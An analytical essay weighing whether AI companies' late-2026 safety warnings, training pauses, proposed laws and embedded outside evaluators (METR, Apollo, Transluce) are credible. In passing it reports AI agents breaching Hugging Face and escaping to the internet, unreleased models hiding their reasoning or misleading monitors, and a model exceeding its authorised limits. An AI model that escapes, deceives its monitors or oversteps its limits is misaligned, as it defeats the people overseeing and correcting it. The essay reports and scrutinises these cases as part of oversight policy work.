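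A pause in training can work the same way, within limits. Suppose, for illustration, that being believed is worth $1 billion to any company, and that a sincere one also values the extra safety at $0.5 billion. Only a sincere company would accept a pause that costs $1.2 billion. Accepting a pause that costs $0.8 billion wouldn't show sincerity, because an insincere company would pay that much for the reputation. Outsiders also have to be able to see that the company paid.

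### The warnings and the doubts about them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally badly behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Altman agreed within hours.

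On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of development. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day. They wanted limits on how far AI could surpass people, and wrote that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Google DeepMind also called for strict limits that day, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

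Amodei's September forecast has a date, which makes it harder to back away from than most warnings. But it describes what agents could do if they were both more capable and badly behaved, so it wouldn't be refuted if no such harm occurred in 2027. Outsiders could more easily check Anthropic's disclosure on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. The attack supports the claim that the models are powerful, but it is little evidence of whether people can control them.

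Many people suspected the companies of having other motives. The Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) noted in September that both stood to make money from stock-market listings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the agency that the companies were building "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors and citing safety as the reason. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In December he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories could absorb its fixed costs and companies with many small custom models could not.

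Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, also doubted the companies' motives, but he suspected them of wanting too little regulation, while Sacks thought they wanted too much. Kokotajlo thought the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" public pressure that might otherwise lead to effective action. If he is right, officials should believe the companies' warnings more, but be suspicious of the remedies that come with them.

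Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei's September essay links to his July 2023 Senate testimony on the subject, so the listing can't have prompted his position. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so his consistency doesn't refute Sacks.

The details of the proposal are better evidence. Amodei wanted states to remain free to go further than national law in most areas, while a company seeking comfortable rules would probably ask Congress for one weak national law that overrode the states' laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, reports that Amodei also wrote that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. But he backed three bills to further restrict exports of advanced American technology, including AI chips, which would hold back Anthropic's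 Chinese rivals. That at least makes it hard to argue that his warnings are designed to help China.

The importance of Sacks's objection depends on which models a law would cover. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that under the fifth principle, regulators could block models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Most small custom models would presumably fall below such a threshold, but safety advocates would not want to exempt all small models, since people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

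In September Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, made the narrower complaint that the companies were promising to write their own auditing rules and choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from his old agency. In November Amodei partly met this objection by proposing that government agencies or licensed independent organisations test the models, with power to stop a release.

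### What employees said

On 24 November Axios published accounts from more than two dozen sources, which IBTimes UK summarises in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. According to these accounts, some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Models had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control in tests, and some employees wanted to stop training new ones.

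Anonymous accounts are hard to check, but these are harder to dismiss as self-interested than the executives' essays. Employees of a newly listed company often own its shares, and Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the morning of the report, though the report may not have caused the fall. Employees can have other motives, such as winning an internal argument about how fast to go.

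The companies confirmed that they had become more cautious, but not that any particular model had deceived its monitors. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disputed a second Axios report, about Anthropic employees who expected people to hand authority over to AI.

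### What the pauses cost

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, after one of them bypassed security measures and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage is hard to judge because outsiders can't observe a training run. The pause evidently didn't stop OpenAI from competing, since by 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz reported was level with Anthropic's newest model on one index of capability and slightly behind on another.

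A company whose agent has just escaped also has to stop and repair its controls, regardless of its views on humanity's future. Two members of Congress were already demanding answers about the Hugging Face breach, and another escape during the same tests would have been very hard to defend. The September pause is good evidence that OpenAI took the incident seriously, but it does little to show that the company would slow down without such an incident.

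The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to verify, because customers could see that the model wasn't released. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up at most seven weeks of earnings from the model before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product and could have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits from customers. California did sue OpenAI in November, over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

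Anthropic's main commitment was to delay its next model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is a better signal than OpenAI's September pause, because Anthropic had less need to stop. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would be half of a three-month lead.

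The actual setback was probably smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the delay. The company also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But it moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and was transferring more than 100 others. Those people can't also build the next product.

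Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. It also found the delay in Anthropic's 26 October prospectus, which said the company had put off pre-training "for more than a month" to protect its model weights from theft. The post takes this as a sign that Anthropic presented an old decision as a new act of leadership. That criticism is fair, but the prospectus also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences.

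Anthropic also has a commercial motive to protect the weights, since they are its most valuable property. The listing is a less convincing explanation for the November essay. Anthropic had already raised $81.3 billion when it began trading on 19 November, and the essay came out 11 days later, too late to raise the offer price, although it could help shareholders who sold later. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the essay, according to Tech Trenches, and by more than 10% at some point in the day, according to The Business Times. The rise is very weak evidence for Tech Trenches's conclusion that investors did not see the delay as a cost, because they had known about it for a month and a major share index was adding the company that day.

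Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait is a small sacrifice, and because safety research is exempt, Anthropic itself decides which projects have to stop.

Anthropic's best evidence of sacrifice may be its earlier decision to hold back Mythos. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders could see much of this, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and refused to put it on general sale. But a shortage of computing power might have limited sales anyway, and the White House had cited such a shortage when it opposed wider access.

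### Letting an evaluator in

A pause costs an insincere company about as much in lost sales as it costs a sincere one. But a company with something to hide loses more than a sincere one by giving an outside evaluator free access. Embedded evaluators therefore fit Spence's condition for a credible signal better than pauses do, provided they can look where they want and publish what they find.

They could also check promises such as the six-week delay. Amodei called their involvement the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and in September he promised one group of them "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei as conceding that although Anthropic's reports ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

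"Access" can mean many things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- At AL1, evaluators send requests to the model and read its answers (black-box access), with minimal information about how the company built it.
- At AL2, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words (grey-box access), and get substantial information.
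- At AL3, they can examine all its internal workings and retrain it (white-box access), and get comprehensive information.

Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left little time to repeat a test that went wrong. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss or exaggerate a dangerous ability, and Charnock and colleagues expect it to give governments and customers more confidence in the results.

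Each level also adds security risks. Evaluators who can study the safety classifiers learn how to get past them, and an attacker could use their notes. Even the probabilities available at AL2 can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks by letting evaluators study a model without copying it, recording what they open, and keeping sensitive documents in supervised rooms. Other industries already use many of these measures, but they take staff time.

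### The arrangements by December

Anthropic announced its first embedded team, six people from METR, on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, but that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows the three arrangements with the clearest published terms.

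| Evaluators | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Findings on risks, incidents and practices; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, some unreleased, and training data, for four months; OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons | Public reports that explain the limits on its work |
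| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their unedited reasoning, for six weeks | Findings on released models only; OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information |

Anthropic's terms with METR are close to what Amodei promised. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals, the same risk that Charnock and colleagues describe. Anthropic generally tries to share even the architecture when it matters enough. But only METR has these terms, and SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

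OpenAI's terms are further from Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". If an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other staff.

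Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought OpenAI was retreating from the pledge. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), in Mother Jones, was harsher, though Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The article noted that METR's assessment of OpenAI would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October, and that the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach had spent only six days on site.

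OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their own evaluators, which is awkward even if nobody pays for a favourable report. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI except the cost of computing and equipment, but OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

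The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. The employees' warnings in November were mostly about such models. If Transluce found that an internal model had deceived its monitors, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public. The agreement names no government body as a recipient.

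The pilots still have some value despite these limits. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and Apollo has a similar right to describe its conditions. Readers will then know that something is missing, which they usually don't when a company writes its own report. Officials could take a long list of refusals as a bad sign, much as Grossman's buyers assume the worst when a seller stays silent.

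### The White House accord's auditor

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

An auditor normally checks at intervals whether a company follows its own rules. The auditor might find that the company ran every test it promised, but not learn whether those tests could detect a deceptive model. An evaluator working inside the company can follow up a surprising result while training continues. The accord has the advantage of covering Google, Meta and xAI, whose chiefs did not make Amodei's and Altman's pledge in September.

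OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro). The assessments may well satisfy that promise, which is much easier to keep than a promise of employee-like access. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge. In a voluntary scheme, a company can choose which of its promises to be judged by. The law that Amodei proposed in November would remove that choice, but Congress had not passed such a law by early December.
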